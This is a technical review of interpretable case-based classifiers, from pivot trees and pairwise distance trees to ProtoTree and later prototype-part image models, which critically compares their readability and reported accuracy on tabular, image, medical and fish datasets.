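The developers consider the proximity split the easiest to read, especially for images and text, and they are probably right. A person can try to judge by eye whether an image is more like one picture than another, but not whether its similarity to a picture is at least 4.48. That number comes from a threshold tree for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but it isn't the value the tree uses. To make the figure easier to look at, the developers subtracted each threshold from the largest threshold in the tree, rounded up. The displayed number therefore depends on the other nodes and can't be compared with the same number in a different tree. The weighted sum is the hardest to read, since a person would have to judge two similarities and then trade one off against the other.

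Proximity splits have another advantage, which follows from the geometry. With Euclidean distance, squaring both sides of the comparison and cancelling the common term gives

$$\lVert x-p\rVert < \lVert x-q\rVert \iff 2\,(q-p)\cdot x < \lVert q\rVert^2 - \lVert p\rVert^2$$

so each feature counts in proportion to how much the two pivots differ on it. If two flowers have equally wide sepals, sepal width drops out of the comparison completely. With a table of named features, a reader can therefore put the two cases side by side and see which features matter. For photographs the same formula holds, but the features are the numbers in an embedding, which a reader can't see in the pictures.

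A proximity split also has to send every input down one of two branches. The CIFAR-10 proximity tree, for example, first compares the input with an airplane and an automobile. A photograph of a frog goes to whichever is closer, and a reader learns very little from knowing which one that is.

In the threshold tree for the same photographs, the first pivot is a ship. The developers suggest that it picks out images resembling "large structured objects". But the branch for images similar to the ship leads to a deer pivot and then an airplane pivot, and one of its leaves predicts deer, so the tree can classify a photograph as a deer after counting it as similar to a ship. The split might depend on the background, or on a feature that has no name. The ship's picture alone isn't enough to tell, and the developers' interpretation is only a guess.

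### Two trees for the same flowers

The iris data make a good test because a reader can compare a pivot tree directly with an ordinary one.

| Step | Ordinary tree | Pivot tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the petals are shorter than 2.4 cm, Setosa | If the similarity to pivot 0 exceeds 0.89, Versicolor |
| 2 | Otherwise, if they are narrower than 1.7 cm, Versicolor | Otherwise, if the similarity to pivot 1 exceeds 0.85, Virginica |
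| 3 | Otherwise, Virginica | Otherwise, Setosa |

Both trees have two tests and three leaves. A reader needs only the length and width of the flower's petals to use the ordinary tree. To use the pivot tree, they would also need three things that its rules don't contain: the measurements of both pivots, the scale applied to each measurement, and the formula that turns a distance into a similarity.

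A reader also learns from the ordinary tree that Setosas have short petals and that Virginicas have wider petals than Versicolors. Someone could use these facts to identify irises in a garden. The pivot tree shows only that Versicolors resemble one particular Versicolor, which a reader would already expect.

Mistakes are much harder to notice in a rule of this kind, as the published descriptions show. The 2024 paper describes what appears to be the same pivot tree, with the same two thresholds, but it classifies a flower with a similarity above 0.89 as a Setosa and a flower that fails both tests as a Virginica. Unless the pivots changed between the two papers, one of the descriptions must be wrong, and readers can't tell which from the rules. Anyone who knew that Setosas have the smallest petals would have caught swapped labels in the ordinary tree.

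Cascione and colleagues make two objections to ordinary trees. The first is that each test can cut the data along only one feature, whereas a threshold on similarity cuts out a round region. This difference can matter for accuracy, but it doesn't make the tree easier to read. The second is that ordinary trees are useless to a reader when the features have no clear meaning. This is a much better argument, but it applies to photographs rather than petals. With photographs, an ordinary tree would have to split on something like "the 317th number in the embedding is below 0.4", while a pivot tree at least gives the reader pictures to look at.

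### Results on 45 data sets

The 2026 study covers 20 tabular data sets, 10 of time series, 9 of images and 6 of text. Pretrained networks convert the images and text into embeddings. For most of the image collections, a network already trained to recognise the classes in question produces embeddings of 512 numbers. For text, a general-purpose language model produces embeddings of 768 numbers. The tree compares the time series directly, so a reader looking at two plotted curves sees the same values that the tree compares.

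The table gives average F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers allowed at most 20 pivots.

| Method | Tabular | Images | Time series | Text | All | Pivots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.72 | – |
| Rule set (RIPPER) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.72 | – |
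| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 | – |
| Pivot tree, threshold | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 9 |
| Pivot tree, weighted sum | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 13 |
| Pivot tree, proximity | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 12 |
| Nearest neighbours, using similarities to pivots | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 13 |
| Nearest neighbours, storing only the pivots | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 12 |

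Pivot trees are about as accurate as ordinary trees of the same depth. This improves on the 2024 results, in which a single pivot tree had an average F1 of 0.57 on 24 data sets, compared with 0.64 for an ordinary tree. The developers concluded then that PivotTree worked better as a way of choosing examples for another classifier. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two studies used different data sets and averaged F1 differently. The weighted sum is the least accurate split and the hardest to read, so there is little reason to use it.

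On tabular data, a pivot tree therefore gives up named features without gaining accuracy. On images, it replaces an unreadable tree with one made of pictures and is no less accurate, but both trees do badly. Nearest neighbours scores 0.94 on the same embeddings, so the networks had already separated the classes well and the shallow trees failed to use that separation. For single trees on images, the table contradicts the study's conclusion that PivotTree outperforms all competitors on non-tabular data.

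Depth is part of the problem, because a tree with four levels has at most 16 leaves and so can predict at most 16 classes. On one collection in the 2024 study, which had photographs of 196 kinds of car, the pivot tree scored 0.00 and the ordinary tree 0.01, while nearest neighbours scored 0.86. Someone with many classes to distinguish has to choose between a tree small enough to read and one that can predict every class.

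The method in the row with 13 pivots and a score of 0.79 still stores the whole training set. It uses the pivots only as reference points, describing each training example by its similarities to them, and then takes a vote among the training examples with the most similar descriptions. When the researchers stored only pivots, 12 of them, the score fell to 0.67, so the pivots are good reference points but cannot replace the training data.

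The choice of distance formula matters a great deal for images. The main results use Euclidean distance. When Cascione and colleagues switched to cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, the proximity tree's score on images rose from 0.73 to 0.87. A statistical test across all 45 data sets found no significant difference between distance measures, but only nine of the sets are image collections, so the test could easily miss an effect confined to images. A user could not tell from the pictures in the nodes which formula the tree was using.

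### Mouth ulcers

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Oral Lesion Diagnosis through Prototypical Instances Identification*, Cascione, Setzu and colleagues (2025) applied pivot trees to 535 photographs of mouth ulcers, divided almost equally between neoplastic (tumours), aphthous (canker sores) and traumatic (caused by injury). They tuned a network called Detectron2 on these photographs and used it to turn each one into 256 numbers. Doctors had also picked nine photographs as textbook examples, which the researchers could compare with the tree's pivots.

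They limited the tree to four levels because, in an earlier experiment, participants answered questions about a tree's logic more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence when the tree had more than 16 leaves.

| Method | F1 | Reference cases |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.854 | – |
| Pivot tree | 0.832 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbours on the embeddings | 0.808 | – |
| Nearest neighbours, using similarities to pivots | 0.807 | 5 |
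| Nearest neighbours, using similarities to the doctors' examples | 0.795 | 9 |
| Ordinary tree on the embeddings | 0.766 | – |
| Ordinary tree, using similarities to the doctors' examples | 0.734 | 9 |

The pivot tree came within about two points of the network, which would be a small loss for a readable diagnosis. The gap was larger when the developers returned to this problem in 2026. The threshold tree scored 0.774 with 6 pivots and the proximity tree 0.772 with 11, while the network scored 0.851. The later test set had only 89 photographs, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the change. Still, a doctor should probably expect to lose between two and eight points.

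The doctors' examples made a worse tree than the pivots did. Cascione and colleagues conclude that a good teaching example is not necessarily a good case for telling diseases apart. That is plausible, and it is what one would expect from the six numbers on the line. A doctor who inspects the tree will therefore find cases that a colleague might not have chosen. In the embedding, the pivots were on average about 24 or 25 away from the doctors' examples of the same disease, hardly closer than two random training photographs, which were on average 26.9 apart. For three of the nine pivots, the nearest of the doctors' examples showed a different disease.

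Two of those three pivots appear together on one path. The tree first compares a photograph with a neoplastic case. If the two are similar enough, it compares the photograph with an aphthous case, and predicts aphthous if those two are also similar. Otherwise it compares the photograph with a second aphthous case and predicts either neoplastic or traumatic. This path has no traumatic case, and the researchers suggest that the tree reaches "traumatic" by ruling out the alternatives, as a doctor might.

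That can't be the whole explanation, because neither outcome of the last comparison is aphthous. A photograph that closely resembles the second aphthous case gets a different diagnosis from that case. The doctors' example nearest to this "aphthous" pivot is a traumatic ulcer, only 14.6 away, so the pivot may mark a region of the embedding where traumatic ulcers are common. The tree applies its threshold to the distance alone, ignoring the pivot's label, and the leaf's label comes from the training photographs that ended up there. A doctor who sees a photograph of an aphthous ulcer captioned "similar" would naturally take it as evidence for an aphthous ulcer, but on this path that would be a mistake.

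The researchers planned to address the lack of a traumatic case with proximity splits, which compare the input with cases from two different classes. No doctors used either version of the tree in these studies.

### Replacing the distance with a tree

A distance over all the features is hard to read, even when the features have names. *Interpretable Instance-Based Learning through Pairwise Distance Trees* (Fedele, Cascione and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two medical records with ten measurements each. Each difference is easy to understand, but the Euclidean distance combines them into one number that doesn't show which measurements produced it. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) likewise treats the distance function as a crucial part of the complexity of any model that reasons from stored cases.

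Fedele and colleagues address this by training a second tree to predict the distance. They form pairs of training examples, describe each pair by its features and the absolute differences between them, and fit a regression tree to the Euclidean distances. This pairwise distance tree replaces the Euclidean formula, so each distance comes with a rule, such as "the two cells differ by less than this in area and less than that in smoothness".

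Pivot trees tolerate the change well. The table gives F1 scores on 9 small and 11 larger tabular data sets.

| Classifier and distance | Small data sets | Larger data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot tree, Euclidean distance | 0.828 | 0.704 |
| Pivot tree, distance tree of depth 8 | 0.814 | 0.713 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours, distance tree of depth 8 | 0.790 | 0.597 |

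A pivot tree only compares a few distances with a threshold, and it chooses its pivots using the new distance. Nearest neighbours depends on the exact order of the closest examples, which is probably why a rough approximation makes it worse by a larger amount.

The approximation can be very rough. In the worked example for breast cancer, the distance tree puts one malignant sample 1.90 away from the query, but the Euclidean distance between them is 8.90, nearly all of it due to a single measurement on which the query is extreme. The rule accurately describes the new model, which uses 1.90, but it does not explain the Euclidean distance. A user who took 1.90 to mean that the two samples were nearly identical would be badly misled.

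The explanations are also long. Fedele and colleagues used pivot trees with up to five levels, so a path can have five comparisons. If each comparison requires following a path through a distance tree of depth 8, the reader may have to check 40 tests on features. With the depth of 16 that they recommend as a baseline, the total could be 80. An ordinary tree with five levels needs only five. Each step is readable, but a reader willing to check tests on features could have used the ordinary tree instead.

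### Comparing cases on a few features

Landi, Cascione and Guidotti (2026), in *Interpretable and Accurate Hybrid Decision Trees with Selective Case-Based Splits*, shorten the comparison instead. In their selective pivot tree, each node chooses a small set of features $A$ and measures the distance to the pivot on those features only:

$$d_A(x,p) = \sqrt{\sum_{k \in A} (x_k - p_k)^2} \;\le\; \beta$$

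A proximity version uses the same restricted distance to compare the input with two pivots. To find a split, the standard procedure ranks features by their importance in a random forest, keeps the top few, and tries combinations of them with up to 100 candidate pivots. It then chooses the combination with the highest gain.

They also built a hybrid tree, which tries several kinds of split at every node and uses the one with the highest gain. The candidates include ordinary thresholds on a feature, weighted sums of two features, and comparisons with pivots on all features or only a few. In an artificial example with two features and three classes, the hybrid tree needs three tests. It labels an input green if it is within 0.91 of a green pivot. Otherwise, it labels the input red if it is closer to a red pivot than to a blue one. The last test compares the remaining inputs with another pivot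 on the first feature alone. An ordinary tree of the same depth can't separate the three classes.

On 25 tabular data sets, the hybrid trees ranked above trees with a single kind of split, and the selective and hybrid trees were among the smallest. The advantage in accuracy is less certain than the one in size, because in a separate test on the smaller data sets, with trees limited to four levels, the hybrids had fewer nodes than ordinary trees but were not significantly more accurate. The split at the root of a hybrid tree had an average gain of 0.20 on the small data sets and 0.23 on the large ones, compared with 0.18 and 0.21 for an ordinary tree.

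Landi and colleagues argue that a hybrid tree can never have a lower gain than an ordinary tree, because the ordinary split is always among its options. This holds at the root, where both trees split the same data. Further down, the trees have divided the data differently, so the comparison no longer applies. The researchers also warn that a higher gain doesn't guarantee better predictions. The search is also slow. Training a hybrid tree takes 390 seconds on average, compared with 0.15 seconds for an ordinary one.

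In tests that removed one kind of split at a time, the best hybrid was the one without comparisons on all features. Removing comparisons on selected features made the trees larger and less accurate. So on tabular data, the pivot tree's original idea of comparing whole cases seems to add nothing once a tree can compare cases on a few chosen features.

The readability of such a comparison depends on how many features it uses. With one feature, the test becomes $p_k - \beta \le x_k \le p_k + \beta$, a range the reader can apply without looking at the pivot. Suppose a node's pivot is a Setosa with petals 1.4 cm long, and the rule is "petal length within 1 cm of this flower's". That means between 0.4 and 2.4 cm. No iris in the data has petals shorter than 0.4 cm, so the rule is equivalent to the first test of the ordinary iris tree.

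With two or more features, the units affect which cases count as close. If a rule compares people by age in years and income in dollars, two people of the same age whose incomes differ by $100 are further apart than two people with equal incomes whose ages differ by 30 years. Rescaling the features changes these distances. Landi and colleagues consider two kinds of rescaling as well as the raw values, and keep whichever gives a split the highest gain. A reader therefore has to know which scale a split uses to judge what "close" means there. Their measure of complexity, the number of nodes, doesn't reflect this extra effort, because a range on one feature and a distance over several both count as one node.

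For tabular data, selective splits solve much of the problem of unreadable distances. They show which features the comparison used, and when there are only one or two, a person can check it by hand. But this makes the tree most of the way to an ordinary decision tree, so the remaining argument for pivots is that they can make a tree smaller. Landi and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the smaller tree easier to use. The method offers much less for photographs, because the numbers in an embedding don't correspond to named features.

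## ProtoTree: asking whether an image part is present

A decision tree for photographs can compare parts of images instead of whole ones. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) built such a tree, ProtoTree, in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*. Each node holds a prototype, which the reader sees as a small patch of a training photograph, and tests whether anything like that patch appears in the new image. In their opening example, a bird has a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye, so the tree classifies it as a Scarlet Tanager. They compare this to "Guess Who?", a game in which players identify one of 24 faces by asking yes-or-no questions.

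The researchers came up with the words "red chest" and "black wing" to describe the patches. The tree contains only lists of numbers and the pictures attached to them, and the training images have no part labels.

The idea of a prototype for part of an image came from an earlier network, ProtoPNet. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to learn ten prototypes for each class and to score how strongly each one appears in a new image. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototypical head of that species, and its wing 4.392 to a prototypical wing. ProtoPNet multiplies these scores by learned weights, adds them for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. Each step is simple, but it needs 2,000 prototypes for 200 species. Nauta and colleagues wanted to use far fewer prototypes and to give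 people an order in which to read them.

### From a photograph to a prediction

ProtoTree starts with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, so that its output keeps a rough map of where things are. For birds, the network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with a vector of 256 numbers in each cell. A prototype is also a vector of 256 numbers. If $z_{ij}$ is the vector in row $i$ and column $j$, and $p_n$ is the prototype at node $n$, only the closest cell counts:

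$$d_n = \min_{i,j} \lVert z_{ij} - p_n \rVert$$

The right-hand branch stands for "present" and the left-hand branch for "absent". Their probabilities are

$$P_n(\text{present}) = e^{-d_n}, \qquad P_n(\text{absent}) = 1 - e^{-d_n}$$

Routing is soft, so the image reaches every leaf with some probability. For leaf $\ell$, this probability $\pi_\ell$ is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. Each leaf also has a list of class scores $c_\ell$, which the softmax formula turns into class probabilities. The prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by how likely the image is to reach them:

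$$\hat{y} = \sum_{\ell} \pi_\ell \;\text{softmax}(c_\ell)$$

In a made-up tree with three prototypes, the root's patch shows a red chest, its right child's patch shows a black wing, and its left child's patch shows a long bill. A new photograph's distances to these prototypes, in that order, are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3, which give probabilities of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.10 that each part is present.

| Path | Calculation | Probability | Main species in the leaf |
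|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest, black wing | 0.82 × 0.61 | 0.50 | Scarlet Tanager |
| Red chest, no black wing | 0.82 × 0.39 | 0.32 | Summer Tanager |
| No red chest, long bill | 0.18 × 0.10 | 0.02 | Green Kingfisher |
| No red chest, no long bill | 0.18 × 0.90 | 0.16 | Tree Swallow |

Suppose each leaf gives its main species a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Then the Scarlet Tanager gets 0.97 × 0.50 from its own leaf and 0.01 × 0.50 from the others, or about 0.49 in all. The Summer Tanager gets 0.32, the Tree Swallow 0.17 and the Green Kingfisher 0.03.

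A node gives "present" the higher probability when $e^{-d_n}$ exceeds 0.5, that is, when the distance is below 0.69. This cut-off is the same at every node, whereas a pivot tree learns a separate threshold for each. The 256 numbers all lie between 0 and 1, so at a distance of 0.69 they typically differ by only about 0.04 each. That is a close match by the network's measure, but a person can't check it by eye, and the same is true of a pivot tree's thresholds.

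Training starts from a network that has already learned from other photographs, and adjusts the network and the prototypes together by gradient descent. The leaves have their own rule, because Nauta and colleagues got worse results when gradient descent handled them too. For each training image, a leaf receives credit equal to the share of the true class's probability that it supplied. Its score for class $k$ is the total credit from images of that class:

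$$c_{\ell,k} \leftarrow \sum_{x \text{ in class } k} \frac{\pi_\ell(x)\;\text{softmax}(c_\ell)_k}{\hat{y}_k(x)}$$

If the bird in the example is a Scarlet Tanager, the first leaf supplied 0.482 of the 0.487 and gets 99% of the credit. In practice, the procedure updates the scores after each small batch of images. Nauta and colleagues found that almost every leaf ended up with either one dominant class or nearly equal probabilities for all classes. The formula suggests this happens because softmax exponentiates the totals, so a class whose total is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times its probability, while a leaf that receives hardly any credit stays close to uniform.

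### Making the tree readable

Nauta and colleagues took three steps to simplify the trained model so that a person could read it. They tested these steps on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

The first step was pruning. A tree with nine levels of tests starts with 511 prototypes and 512 leaves. Pruning removed every leaf in which no species had a probability above 1% (an even split would give each species 0.5%), and then removed the nodes that no longer separated anything. This left about 202 prototypes.

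They then gave each remaining prototype a picture by replacing it with the closest grid vector from the training photographs, since a learned prototype need not match any real patch. The replacement was on average only 0.002 from the original, so it can barely change the distance to a new image. They considered only photographs of species that lie below the node in the tree, because a reader might find those easier to relate to the decision. This restriction added less than 0.0001 to the average distance. For some prototypes, then, patches from different species fit almost equally well, and the picture shown depends partly on which photographs they chose to consider.

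Finally, they replaced soft routing with hard routing, either by picking the leaf with the highest path probability or by greedily taking the more probable branch at each node.

| Version of the tree | Accuracy | Agreement with soft routing |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, 511 prototypes | 82.21% | – |
| Soft, pruned to 202 prototypes | 82.19% | – |
| Soft, pruned, with training patches as prototypes | 82.20% | – |
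| Hard, most probable leaf | 82.19% | 99.9% |
| Hard, greedy | 82.07% | 98.7% |

None of the steps lowers accuracy much. Paths have three to nine tests, with an average of 8.3. That average is close to the minimum, since separating 200 equally common species takes at least 7.6 yes-or-no questions on average. The tree can't shrink much either. With seven levels it has only 128 leaves, too few for 200 species, and its accuracy falls to 41.8%.

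The 99.9% agreement does not show whether one path dominates the prediction. A tree with 202 prototypes has 203 leaves, about one per species. If each species has one leaf that assigns it a probability near 1, the species' total probability is roughly the probability of reaching that leaf, so both methods will nearly always choose the same species.

Suppose the distance to the red chest in the example were 0.6 instead of 0.2. The root would then give "present" a probability of 0.55 and "absent" 0.45, and greedy routing would lead to the Scarlet Tanager leaf, which would have a probability of 0.33. But the most probable leaf would now be the Tree Swallow's, at 0.41, and the soft tree would also predict Tree Swallow. The path to that leaf would include "no red chest", although the root had rated a red chest slightly more likely to be present than absent.

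Finding the most probable leaf also requires the similarities at other nodes, so a reader who checks the eight or nine on the displayed path has not checked that this path leads to the most probable leaf. Greedy routing avoids both problems because it uses only the tests on the path. It is 0.13 percentage points less accurate than the soft tree and gives a different classification for about 13 in every 1,000 photographs. These differences seem small, and greedy routing is the better basis for saying that a person can follow the decision.

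Having about one leaf per species keeps the tree compact but leaves little room for variation within a species. Female Scarlet Tanagers, for example, are yellowish green. If an image can reach the species' only leaf only by passing a test that seems to check for a red chest, then either greedy routing misclassifies the females or the test responds to something other than red, and the reader can't determine which from the path alone.

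Nauta and colleagues call the model fully simulatable. That is true of the tree, but by Lipton's strict test a person would also have to work through the network that produces the distances. An eight-level version has about 24 million trainable parameters, of which the prototypes and leaves together make up less than 0.5%.

### How accurate it is

On the bird photographs, ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy with 202 prototypes, while ProtoPNet reached 79.2% with 2,000. On a collection of 196 types of car, ProtoTree reached 86.6% with 195 prototypes, and ProtoPNet reached 86.1% with 1,960. ProtoTree used about a tenth as many prototypes in both cases, clearly because its classes share them. It is much harder to tell what caused the three-point gain in accuracy on birds.

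ProtoTree used a stronger network, ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. ProtoPNet's figure comes from the smaller ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection. However, ProtoPNet had the easier test, because Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird, while Nauta and colleagues left their test photographs uncropped. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets built on other networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7%.

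The same network can score very differently in different papers. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 72.6% on these birds in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) and 84.5% in *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), so a three-point difference between papers is weak evidence about trees.

Comparing one network with and without prototypes would be more informative. Chen and colleagues did this and found that a plain ResNet-34 got 82.3%, 3.1 points more than with prototypes. Nauta and colleagues instead compared ProtoTree with published results for models that were uninterpretable or only showed where in the image they were attending. These models got 85.8% to 87.5% on birds, about four to five points more than a single ProtoTree. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised accuracy to 87.2%, but each prediction then no longer followed a single path. Without results for a plain version of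 the same network, it is unclear how much of the four-to-five-point gap is due to the tree.

Nauta and colleagues also say that a ProtoPNet user has to analyse 2,000 prototypes to understand one prediction, while a ProtoTree user needs at most nine. The comparison is fair if the user wants to verify that no other species scored higher. But a user who only wants to know why ProtoPNet preferred one species to another mostly needs only the 20 prototypes that belong to those two.

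### What a reader learns from "absent"

Arranging prototypes in a tree puts the tests in a sequence and lets a missing part count as evidence. Nauta and colleagues think both features make the reasoning more like a human's, and that using absence as evidence also reduces the number of prototypes needed. To separate two species that differ only in an eye stripe, a tree needs one prototype of the stripe, whereas ProtoPNet would learn ten prototypes for each species.

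Chen and colleagues had deliberately discouraged reasoning from absence and exclusion. Early in ProtoPNet's training, resemblance to one species carries a negative weight for all the others. A later stage pushes these weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it is not that one".

A "present" answer gives the reader more to check than an "absent" one. When a part is present, the computer can mark the matching place in the new photograph, and the reader can compare it with the prototype. "Absent" means that none of the 49 cells came close enough, so there is no match to inspect. The bird may lack the part, it may be facing away, a branch may be covering the part, or the network may have failed to recognise it. The answer is "absent" in all these cases.

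How informative an absence is also depends on the rest of the tree. "No black stripe near the eye" is useful to someone who knows that the remaining candidates include a species with such a stripe. Birdwatchers reason this way, so there is nothing wrong with it in principle. But the displayed path doesn't list the candidates, so the reader has to look at the branch the image did not take.

Because of the routing rule, every ProtoTree has one leaf that an image reaches by failing every test, so the tree can predict that leaf's class without any positive evidence. In the example, that class is the Tree Swallow, so a photograph of a parked car, which has neither a red chest nor a long bill, would probably be classified as a Tree Swallow. Adding levels doesn't prevent this. If an image is at a distance of 5 from each of nine prototypes, it reaches the all-absent leaf with a probability of 94%.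 The explanation for this confident prediction would only list nine parts that the image doesn't contain.

Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024), in *What Do You See in Common?*, rejected negative reasoning for a different purpose: to find traits that related species inherited from a common ancestor. They described ProtoTree's prototypes as "purely discriminative". A patch can split the data well without showing anything that the species within either group have in common. Their own model uses a given evolutionary tree of the species, learns several prototypes for each branch, and counts a prototype only in favour of its branch.

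Manogaran and colleagues also had to stop their model from learning prototypes that were too specific. A network could recognise the cat family with one prototype for the lion's mane and another for the bobcat's spotted back. Both would help with classification, but neither is a trait of cats in general. They therefore penalise prototypes that don't appear in every species below a branch. The model can also mark a prototype as too specific, so it doesn't have to present a common trait where none exists.

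### The leaf and the curved branch

Nauta and colleagues inspected several of their trees and concluded that the prototypes were generally meaningful and grouped similar species together, though they also reported exceptions. One node separated the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by the presence of a green leaf. Terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them, so a leaf is good evidence against a tern, even though it isn't part of either bird. The path to the White-breasted Nuthatch in another example included a patch of sky.

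The ProtoTree paper counts the leaf as an advantage of the tree, because it revealed a bias the network had learned. The paper suggests that a person might correct such a node by choosing a better patch by hand. This is a good argument as long as the patch is easy to interpret. A leaf stands out among bird parts, but a patch containing both feathers and background might not.

One of their own examples was ambiguous in this way. On the path for a photograph of a Tree Swallow, the sixth prototype counted as present, but they couldn't tell whether it had matched the bird's white chest or a curved branch. More generally, they found it was not always clear why the model treated an image as highly similar to a prototype. They proposed adding a note on whether colour or shape mattered most, or showing a group of patches instead of one.

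*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that use prototypical parts, still lists the problem as unsolved, because a match doesn't show whether shape, colour or texture was responsible. The survey illustrates the difference between human and computed similarity with a ProtoTree path on which every match scored between 0.960 and 0.993, although people may see little resemblance. A score of 0.960 corresponds to a distance of 0.04, far below the cut-off of 0.69, so none of these matches was borderline.

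Nauta and colleagues also note that prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes less clear than those near the leaves, which they attribute to the tree's binary structure. Near a leaf, a patch only has to distinguish a few similar birds, but at the root one patch has to divide all 200 species into two groups, and there may be no recognisable part that does so. They suggest trying nodes with several prototypes and more than two branches. Every path begins at the root, so an unclear prototype there weakens every explanation and gives readers little reason to trust the prototypes that follow.

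### Later trees, and the return to flat models

A few researchers have continued to build prototype trees. In *An interpretable framework using foundation models for fish sex identification*, Miao and Hung (2026) applied ProtoTree's method to the delta smelt, a small endangered fish from California. Their model, FishProtoNet, has three levels of tests and marks each prototype as "Present" or "Absent". They compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The table gives their accuracies and the accuracy of always guessing "male".

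| Life stage | Always "male" | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | FishProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before spawning | 58.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% | 54.8% |
| Early spawning | 53.3% | 54.4% | 81.6% | 74.4% |
| After spawning | 52.5% | 81.8% | 85.5% | 81.2% |

For the youngest fish, none of the models did as well as always guessing the same answer. Miao and Hung write that FishProtoNet beat ResNet-50 at all three stages, but in their figures it was slightly behind at the last stage. In early spawning, FishProtoNet was 20 points ahead. The tree probably didn't cause so large a gap, since FishProtoNet itself uses a ResNet-50. Differences in training may explain it better.

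Miao and Hung chose this fish partly because people find it hard to tell the sexes apart by eye. A box around part of a fish shows a biologist where to look, but it doesn't explain the decision if the biologist can't see the difference there. Before training the tree, Miao and Hung cut the fish out of their backgrounds, because heat maps, a post-hoc method, had shown an ordinary network responding to the bottom of the tank, the same sort of error as with the catbird's leaf.

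*Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes another tree, which uses words instead of pictures. The method groups similar classes into a hierarchy, and a language model names each group from the list of classes in it. Readers then don't have to guess what a patch shows. But each name describes the classes below a node, and may not describe the features that send an image there.

Most research on prototypes has gone back to flat models, which add up similarities as ProtoPNet did. *ProtoMask* (2025) names only three prototype networks with a tree structure, including ProtoTree, and all three date from 2022 or earlier. Another of the three, ViT-NeT, puts a tree on top of a vision transformer. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) criticises ViT-NeT because most of its interpretability comes from the tree, which adds many parameters. That objection hardly applies to ProtoTree, whose tree is tiny compared with its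 network. *ProtoMask* uses separate prototypes for each class, arguing that they are easier to interpret. Sharing prototypes between classes reduces their number but can make each one more complex. This is a direct objection to ProtoTree, which is small because its classes share prototypes.

Accuracy is another reason for the change. Carretero and colleagues' model, OPAL, has five fixed prototypes for each class and no tree. It classified 85.6% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 84.2% for the same network without prototypes, so a model with prototypes no longer has to be less accurate than one without. They also compared OPAL with eight earlier interpretable models on five image collections, and ProtoTree was the only tree among the eight.

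| Images | ProtoTree | Range of the other seven earlier models | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.2% | 74.7–85.5% | 85.6% |
| Cars | 86.6% | 83.2–92.6% | 90.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 75.0% | 80.8–92.1% | 92.8% |
| Dogs | 58.9% | 71.7–80.8% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 17.5% | 83.4–95.0% | 96.1% |

ProtoTree was competitive on birds and cars, the two collections for which Nauta and colleagues had designed it, and came last on the other three. On flowers it scored 17.5%, while every other model exceeded 83%. Carretero and colleagues don't explain this result, but they note that another group had also found low accuracy on flowers and dogs. The flowers score looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what a tree can represent. In either case, the good results on birds and cars don't show that the method will work on a new problem.

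Flat models have also become easier to attach to existing networks. Janusz and colleagues leave the network unchanged and train only prototypes and the weights that connect them to classes. With a ResNet-50, their method reached 82.5% accuracy on birds, two points below the ordinary network. It also works on ImageNet, where earlier prototype models had trouble.

However, the readability of flat models is still an open question. Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on part prototypes from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that the models were still less likely to be used than black boxes, partly because their prototypes were low quality. The number of papers peaked in 2023 and then fell. They suggest this may be because the remaining problems are difficult, although their method of collecting papers could also have affected the count.

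Nauta and Seifert themselves moved to a flat design with PIP-Net in 2023. PIP-Net adds up weighted similarities and can withhold a classification when no prototype clearly matches, so a model trained on birds need not label a photograph of a car as a bird.

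## Whether the displayed example shows what the network compared

ProtoTree and most flat prototype models explain a match by showing two image patches side by side. But the network compares embeddings, and a separate step maps those embeddings back to image patches. This step can mark the wrong part of a photograph. Even when it marks the right part, the reader still has to guess which property of the patches made their embeddings close.

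Both difficulties arise with the photograph of a Tree Swallow. Nauta and colleagues couldn't tell whether a prototype had matched the bird's white chest or a curved branch. Even if they had known it was the chest, the match could still have been due to its colour, its outline or the texture of its feathers.

### From a grid cell to a patch

ProtoTree's display is based on the assumption that each cell in the 7-by-7 grid summarizes the 32-by-32-pixel square in the same position. ProtoTree takes the cell closest to the prototype, sets the other 48 to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph (upsampling), and draws a box around the bright spot. If the closest cell is in the second row and fifth column, the box lands around pixel rows 33 to 64 and columns 129 to 160.

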